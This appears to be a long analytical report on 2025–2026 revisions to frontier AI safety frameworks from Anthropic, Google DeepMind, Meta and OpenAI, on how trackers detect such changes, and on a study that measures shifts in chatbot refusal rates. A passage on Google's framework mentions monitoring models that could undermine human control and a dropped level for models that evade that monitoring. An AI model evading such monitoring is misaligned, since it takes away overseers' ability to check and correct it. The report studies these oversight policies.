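Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year when the news broke, on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic over military use. The ultimatum was about contract terms. The timing made it natural to suspect a connection, but the Pentagon's pressure may have affected how people read the news more than it affected the policy.

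Together, the post, the policy and the interviews put the case at step 1 of the disclosure scale. The post alone would put it closer to step 2.

Some smaller changes were at step 2 in any case. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. It had also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic had promised to record the differences between versions in its changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 only calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post. The company did not publish a redline for this version either.

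### The "living document" defence

Anthropic ended its post by arguing that the policy "was always planned to be a living document". The argument has a lot in its favour. Anthropic wrote the first version when its models were essentially chatbots, and Williams and Freund agree that frameworks have to change as models do. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that loosening a promise is dishonourable. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, pointing to how long this revision had taken.

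The defence works well for the technical parts of the policy, such as how often to test a model, but less well for the central promise, because Anthropic had itself treated that promise as fixed. In the October 2024 changelog for version 2.0, it described a more flexible approach to risk "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably conclude that the commitment would stay even if the tests changed. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

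Turner's objection to Google's case-by-case approach, that a promise is supposed to bind people in advance, also applies to judging every revision on its merits. If Anthropic drops a promise whenever it sincerely concludes that the promise is a bad idea, outsiders are relying on its judgement at that moment. They may be right to trust that judgement, but the promise gives them little extra assurance.

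### Four smaller revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The entries below come from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest version. The direction of each change comes from comparing the text with version 3.0.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; notes that Anthropic may pause even where the appendix does not require it; changes how it uses internal feedback | Mixed |
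| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the trust | Stronger |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changes when Anthropic must publish an update on a single model | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrows the research threshold; reduces who must see unredacted reports; lets reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; requires disclosure of redactions; lets reviewers divide a report between them | Mostly weaker |

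On its website, Anthropic presented version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold and listed a third item, about internal feedback. Version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog does not mention that the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the authors. The loss is small, but it removes one of the few checks on a report the company writes about itself.

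In a new sentence, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. This adds less than it seems to, because Anthropic had always been free to pause and the sentence does not require it to.

Version 3.3 is harder to classify. Anthropic's old threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires a model to be able to replace a kind of expert of whom perhaps a few hundred exist, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model that gives useful but limited help might therefore cross only the old threshold, while one that can replace an expert in making a somewhat less destructive weapon might cross only the new one.

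The threshold for automated research matters most because it also determines when a model counts as highly capable, which in turn can trigger the promises to delay and the duty to get an outside review. A company can now meet it in either of two ways:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost;
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

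In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9), a much higher bar than making each researcher twice as productive.

In July the company decided that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For instance, the threshold would not be met if progress from other sources fell to half its usual speed and AI made up the difference. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this example there may be no acceleration. That aim is defensible, and the changelog explains it clearly. But the decision means Anthropic could depend heavily on AI for its research without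 any of the promises linked to the threshold taking effect.

Version 3.0 made headlines, but only small websites seem to have covered these four updates. Anthropic did publish redlines and website notes for the first three, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on recent changes to the policy.

### The threshold and the pause in November

In early November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold and might rewrite the policy, according to the daily news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this on what it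 expected from future models.

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic had reached roughly the level at which the old policy would have been hardest to keep. It had expected that level to require ASL-4 security or better. Under the old rules, it would probably have had to show that it had such security, stop, or openly use its exit. Critics can fairly say that the commitment disappeared shortly before anyone could test it. Karnofsky had foreseen this and argued for changing the policy early because a last-minute change would have looked worse.

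The announcement also partly supports his argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when it could have waited for stronger evidence. But it did so in a prospectus, where a company can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so the law may have prompted the declaration as much as the new policy did.

Outside review has gone beyond the policy's minimum. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. The public would not have learned of that doubt from Anthropic's report alone. However, METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at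 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. Amodei had argued for slower progress since September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to catch up. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he has proposed laws to slow it down, which goes some way towards what Williams and Freund had asked for.

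He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks two weeks is absurdly little. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and after reading the new offer he revised the comparison to braking from 90 to 85.

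The pause on releases weakens the claim that a company will never stop unless a rule forces it to. It also makes Anthropic's position in February look more cautious than some critics feared, since the company chose a pause it had declined to promise. But Amodei described the new steps as voluntary and only hopes to formalise them over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is planning a policy framework on the pace of development. Until Anthropic writes the steps into its policy, it can end them without revising the policy, and someone who checks only the changelog would not know they had existed.

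## Telling a weakening from a clarification

OpenAI listed a new permission to lower its safeguards under the word "Clarify", and Anthropic presented the end of its pause commitment as a switch to "more realistic" commitments. Companies choose these labels themselves, so readers have to compare the old wording with the new to tell whether a commitment has become weaker or stronger.

A clarification settles something the old text left unclear, and the company still has to do everything it had plainly promised. Many revisions mix clarification with weakening.

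### Five points to compare

| Point | Question | Example of a weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models and risks does the clause cover? | The company drops a risk from its list |
| Trigger | What has to happen before the duty starts? | "Every three months" becomes "regularly" |
| Verb | How firmly does the company promise to act? | "Will" becomes "aims to" or "may" |
| Discretion | Who can waive the duty, or decide that it doesn't apply? | The company adds an exception that it judges itself |
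| Checking | Who verifies that the company did it? | An internal review replaces an outside audit |

A revision can change one part of a clause and leave the rest the same. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind was "aiming to" test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 2.0 (2025) changed "aiming to" to "intend to" and replaced the exact schedule with a plan to test the company's most powerful models "regularly". The verb is about as soft as before, but outsiders can no longer tell when a test is overdue.

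If a revision makes a clause stronger on one point and weaker on another, it helps to apply both versions to an imagined case. Suppose a model triggers the old duty a month before a planned launch. If the company would have had to delay under the old text but can go ahead under the new one, the change is a weakening, even if other parts of the clause improved. The change may still have been sensible, since the comparison shows only whether the clause got weaker.

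### Why a longer document can promise less

Google's framework had 7 pages in its first version, 9 in its second, 16 in its third and 20 in version 3.1. Over those revisions, Google removed the only sentence in which it said it would stop.

Counting clauses would not show whether a revision weakened a safety framework. A loan agreement could gain ten pages on how the borrower reports its accounts but lose the sentence with the repayment date, leaving the lender less protected. Most clauses in a safety framework change little about what the company does, because it would test its models and protect their weights anyway for commercial reasons. The few clauses that could delay a launch matter much more.

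In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve its response to a dangerous model. It removed the names in version 3.0. In version 3.1 (2026), it added a section on governance, where it wrote that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" without saying to whom. A reader who compared only versions 3.0 and 3.1 would see an added section, but Google had told the public more in version 2.0.

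Additions can be valuable, but they don't cancel out a removal. It is safer to list the two separately.

### What happened to Google's promise to stop

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model set off the early-warning tests for one of these levels before the protections were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". One such protocol was a more precise test, so from the start Google had an alternative to stopping. But either option had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that Google deployed no model at that level without appropriate safeguards.

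| Point | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deployment and development | Deployment and development | Conditions on both, but fewer on development |
| Trigger | A model sets off the tests before protections are ready | Google judges that available protections may not be enough | Google finds that a model has reached a critical level |
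| Verb | "would put on hold" | "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold |
| Discretion | Google can add protocols instead | Adopting the framework "may depend" on other companies | Google can accept security that matches comparable models |
| Checking | Nobody named | Three internal councils, as examples | "Appropriate governance function" |

Google published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025, the day it dropped its list of banned AI applications. The change from "would" to "may" is the clearest weakening in the series. Google could now write a response plan without a hold and still comply with its framework. It also added that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's list of updates at the end of the document includes a later correction to a web link but neither of these changes.

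Google removed both sentences in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Removing the sentence about other companies was an improvement. Google replaced the hold with conditions for treating a model's risk as acceptable. For a model that could help with attacks, it wrote that safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not further development". Security against theft is a condition for both deployment and development, but Google can meet it by judging its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models.

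Google's commitment on development is weaker than in 2024, because Google doesn't say that it would stop if its security were inadequate, and it decides for itself whether the security is adequate. These conditions can fairly be read as still implying a pause, since inadequate security would make the risk unacceptable for further development, and Google should then presumably stop.

The promise about deployment held up much better. In every version since 2.0, an internal body has had to accept the safety case for a model before Google releases it widely. Version 3.1 also contains a small strengthening that is easy to miss. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for acceptable risk with "if, for example", and Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1, which turned the examples into actual conditions.

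### What Google added, and what else it changed

Google's additions were substantial. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. It called the threshold exploratory, but a model that reaches it needs an approved safety case before external release.

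In the same version, Google extended that requirement to large-scale internal use of models that accelerate AI research. In version 3.1, it replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", meaning uses such as automating research or building security infrastructure. This change is mixed, because the requirement now covers small but dangerous projects and no longer covers large harmless ones.

On misalignment, Google weakened its approach and later strengthened part of it. In version 2.0, it planned to monitor the reasoning of models that might be able to undermine human control. In version 3.0, it made the misalignment section "illustrative only" and wrote that monitoring "may be applied". In version 3.1, Google DeepMind promised to assess these models periodically and to apply safeguards wherever it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable. But it dropped a higher level for models that could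 evade the monitoring. In the changelog for version 3.1, the first in the series to describe what had changed, Google mentions the reorganised section but not the removal of the higher level.

Several triggers also changed:

- In 2024 Google had a threshold for models that could help an expert develop new biological threats. From version 2.0 on, its biological threshold covers only people with limited or moderate resources, though Google widened it to chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. In a footnote, it explained why it had removed a separate category for autonomous models, but not why the expert threshold had gone.
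- The first threshold for AI research originally applied to a model that "could" significantly accelerate research. Since version 3.0 it has applied to one that "has been used" to do so, which means that progress must already have sped up. Google's early-warning thresholds should give some notice before then.
- The second research threshold became stricter. In 2024 a model had to automate AI research at "a fraction of human labor costs". Now it only has to do so at a comparable cost, so the duty starts earlier.

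Another change concerns the rule behind the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think. That rule required new evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. Two months after the dispute, in version 3.1, Google DeepMind limited the requirement to material increases that Google believes could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

A good argument for this is that a model that gets much better at translation doesn't need new tests for bioweapons. But Google previously said it tested again because those reasons might no longer hold, and now it has to expect that they won't hold before it tests. The changelog covers this under "more detail on our risk management process". The timing doesn't prove that Google was responding to the criticism, but the new wording would have made its first defence of Deep Think easier.

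A member of GovAI reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and called it "a meaningful improvement". The reviewer especially praised the new, earlier thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and the stronger protection against insiders. The main criticism was that Google still didn't say who could block a deployment. The reviewer also noted that version 3.1 was the only one without a press release, though Google DeepMind (2025) added a note about it to the announcement of version 3.0.

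The reviewer's verdict is reasonable for a comparison with version 3.0, which no longer had the hold clause, but a comparison with version 1.0 leads to a less favourable one. A company that revises its framework often can remove a promise in one version and publish real improvements in the next, so comparing the newest text with the oldest as well as the previous one is useful. Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest in late July 2026.

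### Meta takes out "stop development"

Meta's revision is almost the reverse of Google's, because it made the wording much softer but kept most of the duty. In version 1.1 of its framework, from February 2025, Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the critical level of risk and Meta could not reduce that risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in an accompanying table. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026, keeps nearly the same sentence but omits "stop development and".

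Meta also changed the headings in the table. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

Further down, however, Meta wrote that it "will only continue development" of a critical model if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. So under either version, Meta would have to stop developing a critical model if it had no working safeguards.

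Meta's new trigger is broader. Under the old rule, a model was critical only if an attack would not happen without it. Now a model is also critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta also added loss of control to its list of risks, promised a report with each major release and named the two officers responsible for decisions.

Some provisions did get weaker, although the revision weakened Meta's wording more than its promise to stop. Meta used to limit access to a critical model to "a small number of experts", and now promises only "heightened access controls". The new table also allows development if risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the "moderate or lower" in the text below it. If the two conflict, Meta could rely on the vaguer one.

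### The Future of Life Institute's assessment

The broadest assessment of these changes so far is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Its finding that four companies have "weakened or voided" their pause pledges appears in the report's summary. In the fuller discussion of safety frameworks, the institute attributes the judgements on OpenAI, Google and Meta to a single reviewer. It gives little detail there about any of the four:

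| Company | Reason given in the discussion | What the texts show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one that depends on competitors | Weaker, though it still promises to delay in two situations |
| OpenAI | It can adjust its requirements in response to competitors | A new exception, but the rule to halt development at the Critical level remains |
| Google DeepMind | It "effectively voided" earlier pause commitments | The hold on development is gone, but the conditions on deployment remain |
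| Meta | It "backslided" | Softer wording, with most of the duty intact |

The finding is therefore strongest for Anthropic and Google. This fits the institute's recommendations, which urge those two companies, but not OpenAI or Meta, to reverse their retreat on pausing. "Weakened or voided" accurately describes the group, but it covers four quite different changes.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, went further on the Future of Life Institute's website. He said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Neither Google's framework nor Meta's explicitly permits that, since both companies must first judge the remaining risk acceptable. But Russell's worry has some basis, because Google's framework lets the company treat weak safeguards on a rival's model as a reason to think its own release adds little danger.

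The grades are less useful than the finding for judging a revision. They rate a company's current practices, so Anthropic got the highest mark for its safety framework, a B-, despite the retreat. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in the same edition that criticised it for backsliding. An average over many indicators can easily hide the loss of one important clause.

The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents, but its own reviewers did the scoring and chose how much weight to give each indicator. Not every reviewer graded every category, individual grades are confidential, and one member of the panel was new. A framework's grade could therefore change between editions even if the company had not changed the text. Scoring the old and new versions together, with fixed weights, would avoid that problem, though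 the average could still hide the removal of a clause.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own campaigning, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. These objections matter more for the overall ranking than for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' documents.

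The institute also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. This support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreeing to stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. The companies have not specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

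## How trackers and journalists find the changes

Some outsiders write programs that check company documents for revisions every day. Others read the documents themselves, or happen to remember an earlier version of a page.

### How a monitoring program works

Most automated trackers follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Fetch each document on a schedule, usually once or twice a day.
2. Strip out menus, scripts and anything else that isn't part of the document.
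3. Store a dated copy with a cryptographic hash.
4. If the hash has changed, run a diff against the last copy.
5. Filter out trivial edits.
6. Have a person read the rest.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long whether the file is a paragraph or a book, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. A tracker can check hundreds of documents a day by comparing codes, and run a diff only when a code changes.

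The hash also helps if a company later disputes what it published. Anyone can recompute it from the stored copy and see whether the file has changed since the tracker recorded the hash. But the hash doesn't prove where the text came from, because a tracker could also hash a forged page. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that monitors the policies of 343 platforms, also keeps the page's address, the time and the server's response, as it describes in *How the archive is captured and verified*. Where possible, it adds a reference to the Wayback Machine's copy, which is better evidence because somebody else holds it.

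OpenSanctions compiles data on sanctioned people and companies. In the last step of its guide *Change detection*, a reviewer decides whether the substance changed, only the presentation changed, or the effect is still unclear. If it is unclear, the reviewer leaves the old hash in place, so the warning keeps coming back until somebody understands the edit.

### Where each step breaks

A tracking failure is hardest to notice when the document has moved. Companies often publish safety frameworks as PDFs and may put a new version at a new address. A program that keeps fetching the old address gets the old file, computes the same hash and reports no change, possibly for years. OpenSanctions deals with this by watching an index page where links to new versions appear. For safety frameworks, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists company policies and the dates of their latest updates,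 can serve as an index, but somebody at METR has to notice a new version before it appears there.

Websites also block automated requests. *Terms of Service Tracker*, a write-up of one tracking system, warns that a site may slow down, refuse or ban a sender that makes 1,000 requests at once. Sites can block web archives too. If a tracker stores the error page as a new version, it will report that the company has deleted its whole policy. If it skips the failed fetch, it may stop watching the document without anyone noticing.

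Many pages arrive nearly empty, and a script then fills in the text. A simple program saves the page before the script runs and misses the policy. ConductAtlas uses a *headless browser*, a web browser that runs without a screen, but it still has to detect when the page has finished loading.

If a program keeps a page's advertising, timestamps and footers, the hash changes constantly, which OpenSanctions warns will "train maintainers to ignore warnings". But stripping too much can remove a footnote, which is where Anthropic narrowed its rule on insider theft. Similarly, a filter that ignored single-word edits would remove most typo corrections, but it would also have hidden Anthropic's change from "most insider risk" to "basic insider risk".

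Someone who starts tracking late has to rely on web archives for older copies. According to *How it works* from The Narrative Map, a tool that traces edits to news articles, the Wayback Machine saves major breaking stories several times an hour but may save quieter pages only once a month. With monthly copies, a tracker can date an edit only to within a month and can miss one that the company soon reverses. Checking twice a day narrows that window to about 12 hours.

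### Twenty-two changes that probably weren't

ConductAtlas is a good example of how much noise automated monitoring can produce. Between 4 July and 30 September 2026, it logged 22 updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a document about how the company's safety practices fit new laws. It looks as if OpenAI was rewriting its rules every few days, but the entries in ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* describe something much duller:

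| What ConductAtlas logged | Entries |
|---|---|
| New links to related articles, sometimes with formatting changes | 12 |
| Formatting only, such as the page title or an audio button | 4 |
| "No material change detected", with no difference listed | 1 |
| A count of altered sentences, with no description | 5 |

None of the 17 entries in the first three rows involves a change to the framework. If all five undescribed entries did, they would make up 23% of the 22 entries. But they look much like the others, since each altered one to three sentences on a page of eight.

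Much of the formatting noise probably came from ConductAtlas' program. On 6 July the page's title disappeared from the captured text and the word "Loading…" appeared. The title replaced "Loading…" four days later, but on 12 July it was gone and "Loading…" was back. The same thing happened three times in September. The program was probably capturing the page sometimes before a script had finished and sometimes after, since OpenAI is unlikely to have kept deleting and restoring its title. On 13 July the title came back along with a button for a 67-second audio version, which was presumably what had been loading. ConductAtlas gave the button its own record, *OpenAI — OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), with an identifier that it calls "suitable for legal filings".

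A tracker's descriptions can make trivial changes sound important. ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models for its analysis. When OpenAI's list of suggested articles changed on 7 September, ConductAtlas wrote that the framework "now directs readers to different safety and research documentation". In August, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had reorganised its page on safety standards "to emphasize its three-pillar safety approach". But the old and new texts, printed below the summary, have the same three parts in the same order. The differences were a new title, new links and a message that the browser could not play a video.

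More seriously, ConductAtlas was watching the wrong page. It recorded the short announcement that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* itself is a PDF at a different address. OpenAI could have rewritten the PDF, including the chapter on how it approves changes to the framework, without altering the announcement, so the log doesn't show that OpenAI left the framework unchanged, either. A tracker that watched only the PDF and the link to it would have avoided both problems.

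On 8 October ConductAtlas withdrew its records for 4 and 5 September. It explained in *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) that its new text extractor found no difference between the copies. The two corrections are numbered 1100 and 1102, so there have probably been many others. ConductAtlas deserves credit for replacing each withdrawn record with a public notice instead of just deleting it.

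Noise also distorts comparisons between companies. In June, ConductAtlas (2026) counted 36 "governance events" at OpenAI, 19 at Google Gemini and 3 at Anthropic, and concluded that OpenAI changes its terms more often than any other AI provider. But its timeline of OpenAI's changes includes two edits to a language selector and one to the spacing of links. A company whose pages have more elements that change will get a higher count even if it never changes a rule. ConductAtlas's *OpenAI · Governance* leaves out the low-severity entries and lists six significant changes in about seven months.

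The tracking service ConductAtlas catches real edits. In June it reported that OpenAI had cut the description of free users' controls over personalised advertising from its privacy policy. ConductAtlas's *AI governance observatory* also recorded a restructuring of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November. Such entries are hard to find among the rest, and ConductAtlas has some reason to log a lot because it sells alerts, starting at $19 a month.

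### Who runs the trackers

Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to the terms of online services, has a generative AI collection that has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025. Its server is in Bremen, Germany, and it records the English texts that apply in the European Union. These can differ from the terms for other regions. OpenAI, for example, publishes separate EU terms of use. The collection is meant for studying how companies regulate the use of their products, so it suits research on usage policies better than research on safety frameworks.

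A legal clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started an older and much larger collection in September 2023 to see how well AI services complied with draft laws. Volunteers took over when the research project ended. According to Open Terms Archive, the collection covered 141 documents from 48 services, but tracking stopped on 1 December 2025, three weeks after the newer collection began. Even the newer, smaller collection needs regular repairs, and it has a request on its page for help to "restore failing terms".

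In March 2026, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) announced a Transparency Hub, unrelated to Anthropic's page of the same name. The system automatically downloads companies' updated policies and lets users compare versions over time or across platforms. It uses AI to check the quality of each new copy, which might catch some of the errors that ConductAtlas published.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit Tyler Johnston founded in early 2024, relies more on people. It says most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. In the podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, Johnston discussed applying the tactics of animal rights watchdogs to AI companies. The group records changes to AI companies' safety policies, and violations of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower.

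Finding a violation usually requires asking questions. In answer to a question from the group, for example, Google claimed that Gemini 3 Deep Think ran on an older model. Gallagher reports that a week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggesting that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

The group uses its Seoul Tracker to find promises that companies have not kept. It divides the pledge that sixteen companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit into five components and checks each company against them. In February 2025, the Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the pledge. Automated monitoring is poorly suited to this work, because a program has nothing to fetch if a company never publishes a framework, and it may accept a poor document as a real one. The draft that xAI published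 that February consisted largely of placeholders, and the company took another six months to produce a fuller version.

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch by himself in 2024, without funding or an organisation behind him, to list what AI companies should do about safety and score them on it. He planned to keep the scores up to date, but said the response would help him decide whether to continue or mostly drop the project. One person can apply the same standards to every company, but an old score looks the same as a current one, so readers of such a site should check when its author last updated it.

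### Reporters, former employees and forum readers

Only one of the quiet revisions in the earlier sections, the removal of Anthropic's White House pledge, seems to have been discovered through a tracker. Journalists, former employees and attentive readers found most of the others.

Reporters often work from screenshots, as Bloomberg did when Google dropped its ban on weapons work. A screenshot is quick to make and shows what a reader saw, including text that a script added. But screenshots are easy to fake, so it helps when another outlet cites an archived copy, as the Washington Post did in the same case.

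A reporter can also discover a change by asking a company to keep its word. Since its founding, OpenAI had stated in its tax filings that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked to see them in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations (WIRED, *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, 2024). Monitoring OpenAI's website would not have revealed the change, because the company disclosed it in its reply to WIRED.

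Former employees know which promises take a company time and money to keep. Steven Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI, so he was well placed to notice within a day that the company had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models. But OpenAI's legal demand for evidence from one watchdog might now make former employees hesitate to talk, even if the company had a legitimate reason for it. Landymore reports in Futurism that OpenAI served Johnston with a subpoena, which Johnston says asked for every former employee the Midas Project had spoken to and what was said.

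Forum readers are numerous, and some are very expert. They debated Anthropic's 2024 revision in detail, and they correct one another, which a monitoring program does not do. But they choose what to read, and they probably give far more attention to Anthropic and OpenAI than to G42 or Magic. If nobody complains about a company's framework, that may be because nobody has read it closely.

### Estimating what everyone missed

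The overlap between two trackers' lists gives a rough idea of how many changes they missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose tracker A finds *n*₁ changes, tracker B finds *n*₂, and *m* changes are on both lists. B has then found a share *m* / *n*₁ of the changes that A found. If B is just as good at finding the changes that A missed, then B has found about the same share of all the changes. Dividing B's count by that share gives the estimated total:

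*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In a hypothetical example, tracker A finds 40 changes, tracker B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the trackers have found 50 different changes (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are on neither list.

The method assumes that the trackers work independently, and AI trackers often don't. They read the same forums, follow the same people on X and see the same news stories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 60 changes and the trackers still find 40 and 30, but shared sources raise the overlap to 25. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 25 = 48. Together the trackers have found 45 changes, so they would conclude that they had missed about 3, when they had missed 15.

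Shared sources bias the estimate downward because the extra overlap makes both trackers look more thorough than they are. The same happens if some changes are easier to find than others. Even if the trackers never communicate, both will probably catch a deleted ban on a usage page, and both may miss a reworded footnote in a PDF. The estimate excludes changes that neither tracker could see, such as those in private contracts.

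Other problems push the estimate up. If one tracker concentrates on Europe and the other on the United States, the overlap will be small because they are looking at different documents. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 10 of A's 40 changes in the first example were formatting noise, the estimate should be 30 × 30 / 20 = 45 instead of 60. The trackers would therefore have to agree on which documents to cover and what counts as a change before comparing their lists. The estimate is also unreliable when the overlap is small. With counts of 12 and 10, it is 40 if three changes match and 60 if only two do.

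A slower check that avoids the independence problem is to compare the oldest and newest copies of, say, ten documents by hand and count how many of the differences the tracker had logged. This misses any edit the company made and reversed between the two copies, but it can reveal the kinds of change a tracker tends to overlook.

### Finding a change without a document

Trackers can only watch rules that companies publish, but companies also make less visible decisions about which subjects their models should refuse to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for changes in those decisions by repeatedly giving models the same test.

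The researchers started with 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles, which they translated into Chinese. Every two weeks, their program asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article. DeepSeek gets both the original and the translation. The program uses the same text each time, so edits on Wikipedia can't affect the results. It then searches the answers for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat" and calculates how often each model refuses on each topic.

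Encyclopedia articles are mostly harmless, so refusals were rare. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% on the sensitive Chinese topics. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 matched OpenAI's announcement about the new model, which suggests the method can detect a real change.

Dai and colleagues also found two apparent changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, but GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators were passing a bill to let people sue distributors of abortion pills in the week GPT-5's rate rose, but the researchers stress that they can only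 speculate about a connection.

These percentages are based on small counts, and GPT-5's rise to 20% came from just two articles. Models' answers also vary by chance, so the researchers reran some prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 never repeated the article "Abortion", refusing openly 88 times and avoiding the task in other ways 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article they included for comparison.

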